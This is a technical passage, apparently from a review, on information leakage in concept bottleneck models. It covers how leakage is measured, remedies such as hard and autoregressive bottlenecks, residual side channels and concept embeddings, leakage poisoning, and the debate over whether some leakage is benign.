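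Joint training encourages this arrangement because it lowers the total loss. A common loss for yes-or-no answers is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is 0.051 for a probability of 0.95 and 0.105 for 0.90. Giving the 30 lesions in the middle rows the less confident value adds only 0.008 to the average concept loss, while the average label loss can fall from 0.41 to almost zero. The concept weight λ would have to be about 50 to cancel this gain, and even then a finer code, with 0.94 instead of 0.90, would lower the total loss. An incomplete concept list encourages leakage because the label loss can't reach zero without such a code, as it could if the border alone determined the diagnosis.

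Now suppose a dermatologist checks every border and enters 1 or 0. She agrees with the model in all 200 cases. If f treats 1 like 0.95 and 0 like 0.05, it classifies the ten benign lesions with irregular borders as malignant and the 20 malignant lesions with regular borders as benign. Her confirmations reduce accuracy from 100% to 85%. The robot models described earlier also became less accurate when researchers rounded their concept probabilities.

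In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied models that also pass some unnamed values to f. They found that corrections did more harm when the labelled concepts left out more of what the task needed. They also found that training a model to do well when every concept is corrected doesn't reliably prevent errors from increasing when a person corrects only a few.

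### What the label still depends on

Leakage leaves one property of the architecture intact: two images with exactly the same concept values still get the same label.

The stronger claim, that the label depends only on which named concepts are present, is what makes the model worth reading, and it is false. If it were true, two lesions with the same concepts, all correctly predicted, would get the same diagnosis. In the example, two lesions with irregular borders can get different diagnoses when the only recorded difference between them is a concept value of 0.90 versus 0.95. A reader who sees "irregular border: present" for both cannot explain the difference in diagnosis. For the 20 malignant lesions with regular borders, the model predicts cancer while reporting that its only warning sign is absent.

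Leakage also affects what a reader can conclude from f. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease partly from "increased tremors". Even if the predicted probability of tremors is a good predictor of the disease, tremors and the disease may not be strongly correlated in the data, because the probability may carry other information that helps predict the disease.

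Researchers distinguish two kinds of leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga defines in terms of mutual information. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's value for it, and Y the label. Task leakage means that the model's value reveals more about the label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)

Interconcept leakage means that it reveals more about some other concept Cⱼ than the true concept does:

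I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

The border values in the table are a case of task leakage. A "bone spur" value that is higher whenever the joint space is also narrow, beyond what the real association between the two findings would explain, is a case of interconcept leakage. (Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage as useful when the list is incomplete, an argument for the next section.)

### Early tests with irrelevant and missing concepts

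Margeloiu and colleagues first demonstrated leakage in jointly trained models, and suggested that training g without reference to the label would reduce it. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this remedy on an extreme case, a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always absent and could not help with the classification. They trained g first and then trained f on g's probabilities. f should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

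This happens because a probability depends on how far an image is from g's boundary between "four" and "not four". Digits that look a little like a four get a higher value than digits that look nothing like one, so the value places every image along a scale, even if none of them is a four. In this experiment, the scale roughly matched the direction in which the images varied most (correlation −0.72), and that direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains more generally that g projects the data onto a few directions, which preserves some of the data's structure.

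This can happen even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues made random concepts by cutting the space of possible images in two and labelling everything on one side "yes". The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using images of 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
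| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that received the pixels directly was 99% accurate, so 100 meaningless probabilities preserved most of the useful information. Wang and Paschke prove a related result for models built on an embedding of d numbers. If a linear classifier can separate the classes in the embedding, random concepts will very probably keep them separable as long as there are enough concepts, and the number needed grows in proportion to d.

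By the definitions above, the 78.3% from yes-or-no values isn't leakage, though Mahinpei and colleagues also count it as such. The true answers to the random questions themselves contain the information behind that result. The result is still a reason to treat good task accuracy as weak evidence that a concept list is meaningful.

Another of their tests omitted a relevant concept. Each example had three independent properties, and the label was "yes" if at least two were present. The model was given only two of them as concepts. These two agree half the time, which determines the label. When they disagree, the label depends on the third property, which is equally likely to be present or absent, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is 75%. A jointly trained concept bottleneck model was more than 90% accurate at every λ up to 0.1. Each of its two concept values predicted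 the missing property with an AUROC of about 0.75, whereas a value that carried only its own concept would have scored 0.5.

An incomplete list made leakage worse, but even when all three concepts were on the list, each value predicted the other two concepts with an AUROC above 0.6. Adding a spare, unnamed unit to the model with the incomplete list did not help. The unit did not represent the missing property consistently across training runs, and the two named values still predicted that property.

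Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found leakage on realistic tasks whose concept lists were complete. A model trained jointly on the bird photographs with λ = 0.01 predicted all 112 attributes correctly for only 0.1% of the photographs, yet identified species with 82.1% accuracy. Getting every attribute right is a stricter measure than average concept accuracy, because one wrong attribute counts as failure. Sequentially and jointly trained models with soft values still made mistakes even when the researchers supplied the true value of every concept.

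They then trained models on only some of the concepts. A jointly trained soft model remained more accurate than a hard model with the same concepts. When they let the hard model also learn some unnamed yes-or-no values, it matched the soft model's accuracy. This suggests that the soft model's concept probabilities had been carrying information that the missing concepts would have supplied.

### Sufficient but never minimal

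Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage follows from the training objective, which contains no bottleneck in the information-theoretic sense. They consider the score that g computes for each concept before any conversion to a probability. Joint training aims to let f predict the label from all the scores and to let the model recover each concept from its own score. The second goal makes a score *sufficient*, meaning that it contains all the information about its concept. A score is *minimal* if it also contains nothing else, but neither goal requires this. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire image and still satisfy both goals.

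In symbols, ordinary training increases I(Sⱼ;Cⱼ), the information that score Sⱼ gives about concept Cⱼ. A minimal score also needs

I(Sⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = 0

so that once the concept is known, the score reveals nothing more about the image X. Nothing in the usual loss reduces this quantity. If information outside the concepts helps to predict the label, the label loss gives the model a reason to keep it.

Almudévar and colleagues add a third goal, that the concept alone should be enough to predict the score. They compare the distribution of the score given the image with its distribution given only the concept, and penalise the difference, which is an upper bound on I(Sⱼ;X|Cⱼ). If both distributions are normal with the same spread, the penalty reduces to a squared distance:

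total loss = label loss + β Σⱼ (concept loss)ⱼ + γ Σⱼ (scoreⱼ − targetⱼ)²

For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 or −3, as in the earlier discussion of corrections.

Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 correspond to scores of 2.20 and 2.94. Their squared distances from 3 are 0.64 and 0.003, so the penalty falls almost entirely on the benign lesions and pushes their score towards that of the malignant ones. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. This is larger than the gap between the two scores, so if both were equally common, someone who saw a single noisy score would guess which of the two it came from with only about 65% accuracy.

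The clearest evidence comes from MPI3D, a set of artificial images in which seven properties of the scene vary. The task was to name the object's shape, and the concepts were the object's colour and size, the camera height and the background colour. Almudévar and colleagues withheld the object's horizontal and vertical position. They selected the images so that the concepts and the horizontal position together determined the shape, but the concepts alone gave little information about it. They used a similar design for Shapes3D, another artificial set, and withheld some of the available attributes for three sets of photographs.

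| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 100.0% | 100.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 91.6% |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Autoregressive (hard) | 24.2% | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Stochastic (hard) | 24.2% | 29.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| Minimal, low γ | 92.7% | 100.0% | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
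| Minimal, medium γ | 46.0% | 32.2% | 70.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| Minimal, high γ | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, the two models that pass only yes-or-no concept values to f were 24.2% accurate, which is a good estimate of the accuracy possible from these concepts alone. The standard model's 99.9% accuracy must therefore come almost entirely from other information in its scores. This was not visible in its concept predictions, because every concept model in the comparison predicted the MPI3D concepts with 100% accuracy.

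The researchers also measured how much a model's scores reduced uncertainty about the withheld properties, beyond what the true concepts revealed. For horizontal position, the reduction was 35.0% in the black box and 28.1% in the standard bottleneck. The bottleneck's scores also reduced uncertainty about vertical position by 7.4%, although it was irrelevant to the task. With a high γ, both reductions fell to zero. With a low γ, the reduction for horizontal position was still 10.7% and task accuracy was 92.7%, so a small amount of leakage can support most of a model's predictions.

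MPI3D is an extreme case, since the researchers designed it to make the concepts nearly useless, and the results on photographs are less clear. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty reduced measured leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while task accuracy fell by 3.3 points. On the bird images, leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy by 4.1 points. Almudévar and colleagues say the lower accuracy should not count against their method, because it shows that the model relies less on information outside the concepts. This is convincing for MPI3D, where accuracy fell almost exactly to the level of the hard models, but less so for CIFAR-10, where leakage hardly changed and part of the accuracy loss may have another cause, such as the added noise. The researchers acknowledge that removing all leakage is still difficult when images vary a lot.

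### Measuring leakage without knowing what is missing

A developer usually cannot repeat the MPI3D test, because it requires labels for the missing properties. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores that need only the concepts, the label and the model's predictions. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is the extra information that its predicted value gives about the label, as a share of the label's total uncertainty H(Y):

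CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison for two predicted concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)] / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)))

In the example with 200 lesions, the true border gives 0.40 of the 0.99 bits needed to determine the diagnosis, and the four leaky values give all 0.99. The CTL is therefore (0.99 − 0.40) ÷ 0.99, or about 0.60. A model that returned 0.95 for every irregular border and 0.05 for every regular one would score 0.

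Parisini and colleagues report that the two scores strongly predict how a model responds to corrections, better than earlier measures did. A developer can therefore use existing labels to estimate whether corrections are likely to work before asking any doctor to make them.

Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to look for causes of leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) lists three from that work: too little weight on the concept labels during training, an incomplete concept set, and an f of the wrong form. The third can cause leakage even when the concept set is complete. In the earlier example, a knee grade is high only when a spur and narrowing are both present, which a weighted sum cannot express. Joint training can partly make up for this by having g return a higher "spur" value when narrowing is also present,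 but the spur value then contains information about narrowing. Parisini and colleagues also examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector. These leak information about the label by design, and the analysis found that they leak information about other concepts as well.

The two kinds of leakage tend to occur together. Moreau and colleagues trained a bottleneck model to sort news articles using text and pictures, and found that concepts with high task leakage also shared more unintended information with other concepts. Concepts the model predicted poorly had more task leakage than those it predicted well. The model's task accuracy was 98.1%, against 98.5% for a black box, so neither problem was apparent from accuracy alone.

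Low scores do not prove that a model uses its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for four designs on one of their artificial tasks, using a single training run for each:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

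The energy-based model appears to have almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept values don't need to carry extra information.

The formulas can also miss a code that is spread over several concepts. Suppose two concepts are always present and each has a value of 0.90 or 0.95, with all four combinations equally common. If the label is "malignant" when the two values match and "benign" when they differ, neither value alone helps predict the label or the other value. Both scores are therefore 0, yet f can determine the label perfectly by comparing the two values. Joint training may never produce such a simple code, but rounding the values to 0 or 1 and measuring the drop in accuracy would detect it.

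### What each remedy removes and costs

Leakage harms predictions only if g's values contain extra information and f has learned to use it. Some remedies act on f and others on g.

Independent training acts mainly on f. Because f is trained on true values of 0 and 1, it can't learn what distinguishes 0.90 from 0.95. Independent training also lowers accuracy. In experiments by Havasi and colleagues, an independently trained soft model identified 72.8% of the birds, compared with 82.7% for the best jointly trained one.

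A hard bottleneck passes f only 0s and 1s. Havasi and colleagues train f on the true concept values. For a new image, they draw 200 lists of 0s and 1s from g's probabilities and average f's predictions over them. A concept with a probability of 0.90 is present in about 180 of the lists. But if g predicts each concept separately, the lists can contain impossible combinations. If g gives "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each, about a quarter of the lists describe an animal with both.

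Their autoregressive model avoids this by predicting the concepts in order, each from the image and the concepts already sampled. Once a list includes fur, the probability of scales drops to nearly zero. The table compares these designs on the birds and on hospital records, where the task is to compute a patient's early warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever".

| Model | Records: all concepts correct | Records: label correct | Birds: all concepts correct | Birds: label correct |
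|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model nearly matched the best soft model on the birds, slightly exceeded it on the records, and improved when the researchers corrected its concepts. Its lead in concept accuracy on the birds calls for more caution. The label does not influence g in either the independent soft model or the plain hard one, so leakage cannot explain the difference between 48.1% and 68.0%. Longer training may explain some of it, since the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft models for 60. The bird labels also suit the autoregressive design unusually well, for the same reason that they suit updating related concepts after a correction.

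Galliamov and colleagues later found a similar advantage over plain hard models. Their autoregressive model was 76.1% accurate on the birds and 88.4% on the animals, compared with 64.4% and 83.6% for an independently trained hard model. The main drawback is the extra computation. According to Havasi and colleagues' timings, training takes about 4.6 hours on the birds instead of 53 minutes for a soft model, and 58 minutes on the records instead of eight.

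Hard bottlenecks stop f from using the extra information but do not remove it from g. On MPI3D, the autoregressive model's scores contained as much information about horizontal position as the standard model's (28.2% and 28.1%), although f could not use it. The probabilities may therefore still mislead a doctor who reads them as a measure of how clearly a finding shows. A hard bottleneck also cannot make up for missing concepts, which is why its accuracy on MPI3D was so low.

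The minimal models apply an information penalty to g, which removes the extra information from the scores themselves but lowers task accuracy, as described above. A developer also has to choose γ but can't measure the leakage directly. Almudévar and colleagues suggest substitute measures that need only the scores and the concept labels, such as checking whether two scores are more strongly related than their concepts are.

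Galliamov and colleagues use a different penalty and report that it usually improves accuracy. They maximise

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C)

where Z is an internal layer of g and C now stands for the predicted concepts. Across seven kinds of concept bottleneck model, two versions of the penalty raised accuracy on the birds by 0.4 to 4.7 points. On the animals, the change ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3. On a third collection, aPY, a soft joint model improved from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the black box's 86.6%.

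The two sets of results are compatible because the penalties remove different things. Almudévar and colleagues penalise whatever a score contains beyond its own concept, including information that helps predict the label, and they deliberately left useful concepts off their lists. Galliamov and colleagues penalise all information from the image but reward information about the label. Their objective mainly discourages irrelevant detail, which can improve accuracy by reducing overfitting. They also report lower leakage, but the reward for I(C;Y) favours the kind of leakage that made the standard model 99.9% accurate on MPI3D.

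Moreau and colleagues penalise task leakage by adding a version of the CTL to the training loss. They square the difference in information instead of setting negative values to zero, so the loss also penalises cases where a predicted concept reveals less about the label than the true one. They also replace the weighted sum in f with one that first passes each concept through its own learned curve. This makes f more flexible, and a person can still plot each curve. With both changes, they report task accuracy similar to that of black-box models and much lower leakage. The method requires estimating mutual information at every training step. It targets only leakage about the label, and they expect leakage between concepts to fall with it.

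Leakage can persist even when the concept values are uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between a network's internal dimensions and aligns some of them with concepts. They could still predict each of three concepts from any of the dimensions. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, as a number and its square do when positive and negative values are equally common. The method also checks purity using a single number for each concept, while f receives a richer representation that can contain more information.

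Wang and Paschke's tree of classes limits leakage by using only a few concepts for each decision. With m branching points, a tree that used random concepts would need about m times as many as a flat model to keep all the classes separable. This makes it harder for a model to succeed with meaningless concepts, but the proof covers only random ones. A branch that uses a few relevant concepts can still leak class information if, for example, a concept's value is 0.90 for one class and 0.95 for another.

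## Letting information past the named concepts

A strict bottleneck cannot make up for a missing concept, so removing leakage from a model with an incomplete list usually lowers its accuracy. Some designers keep the incomplete list and give the label predictor f a second source of information about the image, called a side channel or residual. Information that the named concepts don't cover then reaches f by a known route instead of through the exact values of the concept probabilities.

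### Extra units and residual predictors

The simplest design, a hybrid concept bottleneck model, adds unnamed units beside the k named ones. The named units learn from the concept labels, the unnamed units learn only from the task label, and f takes both as input.

A residual predictor keeps the contributions of the concepts and the image features more separate. One part computes label scores from the concepts, another computes scores from the image features, and the model adds them. A developer can drop the second part to see what the concepts predict by themselves. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a variant that learns residual directions and then tries to match them to additional concepts that people can name.

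Both designs are open to the objection from Koh and colleagues that a person can't edit one concept in isolation if f also gets information directly from the image. Suppose we add an unnamed value r to the made-up knee model, and r happens to track bone spurs:

grade = 0.2 + 0.3 × spur + 1.6 × narrowing + 0.7 × r

For the x-ray with a spur value of 0.2 and a narrowing value of 0.9, let r also be 0.2. The grade is 1.84, as before. When the radiologist changes the spur value to 1, the grade rises only to 2.08, whereas the strict model's grade rose to 2.64. r is still 0.2, so most of the evidence about the spur is still wrong. This may be why the appendicitis model that used information outside its nine concepts started with the best accuracy but gained little from corrections.

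### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, put the extra capacity inside the concepts. Their model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. From the image, it computes two vectors for "bone spur", one for use if the spur is present and one for use if it is absent. A scoring function, shared by all the concepts, turns the pair into a probability p that the spur is present. The label predictor then receives a mixture:

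vector for the concept = p × (vector if present) + (1 − p) × (vector if absent)

Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, (0.9, 0.4) for "present" and (−0.2, 0.3) for "absent", and p is 0.2. The mixture is (0.02, 0.32). If the radiologist confirms the spur, the model sets p to 1, so f receives (0.9, 0.4).

The extra information survives this swap because both vectors depend on the image. For another knee with an equally definite spur, the "present" vector might be (0.9, −0.5), and f can use the second number to give the two knees different grades. In a standard bottleneck, f receives the same value for every confirmed spur.

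A model trained only on its own predictions might respond poorly when someone corrects them, so the researchers simulate corrections during training by randomly replacing some predicted probabilities with the true values. They call this step RandInt, and later experiments use a replacement probability of 0.25. When the substituted value is 1, only the "present" vector reaches f, so an error in the predicted label adjusts that vector but not the "absent" one.

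Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the embeddings matched or beat ordinary networks on accuracy and gained more from corrections than standard bottlenecks did, while hybrid models responded poorly to corrections. They also tested whether the vectors represent their concepts. For example, they grouped images with similar "bone spur" vectors and checked whether the images in each group all had the spur or all lacked it. The embeddings did at least as well on this test as standard concept values. However, even if every image in a group has the spur, the vectors can still differ by grade, so a high score doesn't rule out leakage. The vectors have plenty of room for extra information, since at a typical size of 16 numbers per concept, f receives 1,792 numbers for the 112 bird attributes.

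The table shows the accuracy of several designs before any corrections, as reported by Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts | Celebrities, 6 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.3% | 25.4% |
| Standard bottleneck | 71.0% | 56.5% | 76.3% | 24.2% |
| Hybrid | 73.7% | 72.1% | 89.4% | 35.4% |
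| Residual predictor | 71.8% | 70.7% | 89.6% | 15.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 76.7% | 74.4% | 90.1% | 34.9% |

Cutting the bird list from 112 attributes to 22 lowered the standard bottleneck's score by more than 14 points and the embedding model's by about two. The hybrid and embedding models also beat the black box by about ten points on the celebrity photographs, probably because they were trained on concept labels and the black box was not.

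### Reducing the overlap

A developer can train a residual not to repeat information already in the concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues call this repeated information concept-residual overlap in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (2026). Their earlier paper, *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023), compared three ways to reduce it. One is whitening, which transforms all the values so that none correlates with any other. Another penalizes correlation between the concepts and the residual but lets the concepts correlate with one another.

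Both of these methods miss nonlinear relationships, so the third penalises an estimate of the mutual information I(C;R) between the concepts C and the residual R. A small network learns to predict an image's residual from its concepts. The penalty measures how much more likelihood this network assigns to the image's own residual than to another image's. If the concepts contain no information about the residual, both likelihoods are equal and the penalty is zero.

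To measure the remaining overlap, the researchers change the inputs to f and check how its accuracy changes. They give f the true concepts, the concepts of a randomly chosen image, or a random residual. For example, CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, and the groups can serve as the concepts. Two hypothetical models could both classify these images perfectly. In one, the residual records only which of the five classes in the group is right. In the other, the residual records the class itself, and f ignores the concepts.

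| What the residual records | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Another image's residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position within the group of five | 100% | 5% | 20% |
| The class itself | 100% | 100% | 1% |

Accuracy with true concepts does not separate these models, but the two random swaps do.

In the 2026 paper, Zabounidis and colleagues tested residual models on five datasets: celebrity faces, CIFAR-100, animals, birds and knee x-rays. In ordinary residual models, the residual overlapped substantially with the concepts. Reducing this overlap with the mutual-information method made predictions depend on the concepts again and made corrections more reliable, and the researchers report no loss of predictive performance.

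Separation may lower accuracy more when f is a weighted sum. Debot and Marra (2025) point out in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that a side channel can also supply combinations of concepts. In the earlier example of a grade that is high only when a spur and narrowing are both present, an unnamed unit can record that both are present, which a weighted sum can't express. This unit necessarily overlaps with the concepts, so removing the overlap would lower accuracy even though no concept is missing.

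*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a residual to the stochastic model described earlier and keeps the relationship between the residual and the concepts, so correcting a concept shifts the residual as well as the related concepts. In the knee example, confirming the spur would also raise r. With 22 bird concepts and 20 residual units, the model was 68.2% accurate, compared with 49.0% for the stochastic model without a residual. On the animal dataset with nine concepts, the figures were 91.8% and 68.4%. Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised accuracy above 90%.

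Even with the updating, correcting the concepts in a model with 500 residual units barely changed its accuracy until the researchers added a training loss that penalises wrong labels when every concept has its true value. The model then responded to corrections about as well as the 20-unit one. The paper also warns that the learned covariance between a concept and the residual can be weak, so that correcting the concept hardly changes the residual.

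### Leakage poisoning

All these tests used images like those in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues asked what happens when the images differ, such as when an x-ray is noisy but a radiologist can still read it. The radiologist should be able to correct the prediction by entering the findings herself. They propose a minimum standard for such corrections. Once a person has supplied some concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that sees only those values, without the image.

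Concept embeddings and other models with side channels often failed to meet this standard. The researchers added black and white specks to test photographs and corrected the concepts in random order. Even with every concept corrected, the embedding model was much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. A standard bottleneck was equally accurate on both, because each correction replaces a concept value with a constant, leaving nothing from the image. In an embedding model, a correction only chooses between two vectors, both computed from the noisy image. The researchers called this failure leakage poisoning.

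Their repair, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part, the same for every image, and a part that depends on the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image-dependent part

Here H(p) is the uncertainty of the predicted concept in bits. The model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and only 3% at 0.6. Concept predictions tend to become less certain on unfamiliar images, so the model keeps less of the image-dependent part when it is least reliable. Training also includes a loss computed from only the fixed parts and the true concepts, and it drops image-dependent parts at random so that f learns to work without them.

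On clean photographs, MixCEM's accuracy was within about two points of the embedding model's. On noisy ones, it responded far better to corrections, with an improvement of up to about 48% on the animals with nine concepts. This advantage also held for blurred, shrunken and distorted images. MixCEM met the minimum standard almost everywhere except on CIFAR-10, where the concept labels came from a vision-language model and were unreliable.

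The repair helps much less without a person's corrections. With 22 bird concepts and noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM identified 29.7% of the birds and the embedding model 24.1%, compared with about 74% for both on clean photographs. The gate also depends on g becoming uncertain, so a model that misreads an unfamiliar image with high confidence will keep the side channel open. And if the image is too poor for the expert to judge the concepts, nobody can make the corrections the method relies on.

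### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's position paper, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. It starts from the premise that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and cites user studies in which people cared more about a model's accuracy than its interpretability. If both premises hold, a useful model needs information from the image that the true concepts don't contain. That information could also degrade the concepts, so the paper sets two conditions for calling leakage benign.

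The condition called sufficiency requires the residual R to supply everything about the label that the concepts leave out:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

For the 200 skin lesions in the earlier example, the concepts leave 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis. If the image can resolve all of it, a sufficient residual must supply those 0.60 bits.

The other condition, localization, protects the corrections. Let Eᵢ be the part of concept i's representation that a correction changes and Rᵢ the part that it leaves alone, and let the subscript −i mean "all the other concepts". Localization requires

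I(Y;Eᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The editable part should give f as much information about the label as the true concept would add to the other true concepts. If the residual already contains the information about the bone spur, the editable part adds nothing and the left side drops to zero, which is how the formula expresses Koh and colleagues' objection.

To meet both conditions, the paper adds a loss computed with all concepts corrected. During training, the model replaces every predicted concept with its true value, leaves the residual as it is, and counts the error in the label. With a sufficiently flexible f, the lowest value this loss can take is

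H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The model can't change H(Y|C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once the concepts are known, so it can reduce the loss only by making the residual more informative. This argument proves sufficiency, assuming that corrections leave the residual unchanged, but it doesn't establish localization. For localization, the paper relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution available. If f already receives the true spur value in its usual place, learning to encode the spur a second time is unnecessary.

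One experiment supports the hypothesis. Espinosa Zarlenga took a black-box model, picked 22 of its internal units and overwrote them with true concept values when computing the extra loss. Although no part of the training required those units to predict the concepts, they learned to do so with an average AUROC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the species predictions.

The main comparison uses the bird data with 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed units was 73.3% accurate, and a strict, independently trained model was 47.6% accurate. With the new loss, the hybrid predicted concepts barely worse than the strict model, with an average AUROC of 0.937 against 0.939. The new loss also did not change which concepts mattered most. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in f. The two models' lists shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as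 many as two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.5). For a hybrid trained without the new loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

Results were similar on four more tasks, but on the one with the fewest photographs per class, a set of 717 types of scene, the researcher had to switch off 75% of the residual units at random during training to keep them from memorising the photographs.

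### Replies to the argument

The bird result supports the first premise less than it appears to. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, a linear classifier given the true values of 22 concepts, chosen by the same procedure, identified 84.9% of the birds. Missing concepts therefore explain only part of the strict model's low accuracy of 47.6%. Most of the shortfall comes from g's mistakes in predicting concepts, so the side channel seems to compensate for these mistakes at least as much as for missing concepts. The animal result supports the argument better. The true values of nine concepts gave 76.2% accuracy, and models with a residual reached about 92%, which they could not have done from those concepts alone.

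Training with every concept corrected also doesn't match practice, where people usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues found that such training doesn't reliably stop partial corrections from making predictions worse.

The position paper dismisses the danger from changed images and misleading shortcuts as a general weakness of neural networks. This is fair for shortcuts, but not for corrections on noisy images. Noise did not affect a standard bottleneck with every concept corrected, so the weakness came from adding the side channel.

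The most serious objection is that someone who sees "spur: 0.2, narrowing: 0.9" and a grade can't tell how much of the grade came from those two values. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that an incomplete list can't fully explain predictions in a strict model either, so explanations will be partial in both cases and the more accurate model is preferable. This argument conflates explaining the disease with explaining the model's prediction. In a strict model with yes-or-no concepts, the concept values may not explain why the patient has the disease, but they do account for the prediction, right or wrong. In a model with a side channel, they may not account for the prediction either.

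### How much the side channel decides

The measurements in the position paper don't settle this objection. Concept accuracy shows that the displayed values are right, and a good response to corrections shows that f uses them, but neither shows how much other information f uses. In the imaginary CIFAR-100 model whose residual records the position within each group, the concepts are always right, predictions collapse if someone changes them, and the residual has no overlap with them. Yet the concepts only narrow the answer to five classes, and the residual always determines which of the five the model predicts. Showing the top five weights has a similar limitation, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

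Debot and Marra propose a direct test. They run the model normally, then run it again with the side channel replaced by something that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average behaviour over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same. If 600 of 1,000 test predictions survive, the score is 60%, and by the inequality the paper uses, the true figure lies within about 4.3 points of that with 95% confidence. (The paper's own example gives two points, which is too narrow.)

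Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the task was adding two handwritten digits with the digits as concepts, which doesn't require the side channel. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the two runs, which lets a developer choose how much accuracy to give up for less reliance on the side channel. Sometimes the loss of accuracy is tiny, as with a model that judged whether a celebrity looked young. It was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it, and the penalty shifted its largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. On the digit task, the loss depended on f. Models with a flexible f could do without the side channel, while those limited to a weighted sum were very inaccurate unless they depended on it entirely.

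Espinosa Zarlenga does not report this score for the hybrid bird model, but we can estimate a rough upper limit. If switching off the model's 500 unnamed units reduced its accuracy to the strict model's 47.6%, at least 25.7% of its predictions would change, so the score could be no higher than 74.3%.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, come closer to reporting a share. They calculate each channel's average contribution to reducing the model's error and give the concepts' part of the total. They limit the side channel with dropout, which switches parts of it off at random during training. In Debot and Marra's comparison, dropout reduced a model's dependence on its side channel, but not as much as their own penalty did.

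Both measures describe a whole dataset, but a radiologist needs to know about one patient. Running the model twice on her patient's x-ray would at least show whether the side channel changed the grade. When f is a weighted sum, the developer could also display the side channel's contribution, which is 0.14 of the 1.84 in the knee example, but the radiologist would still not know what r had measured.

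## Concept sets written or discovered by other models

A side channel makes up for a short concept list without naming the missing concepts. A longer list would name them, but people would have to label each added concept in thousands of images. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found three ways to have other models do most of this work. All three start from a trained image network that turns each image into an embedding z, a list of d numbers.

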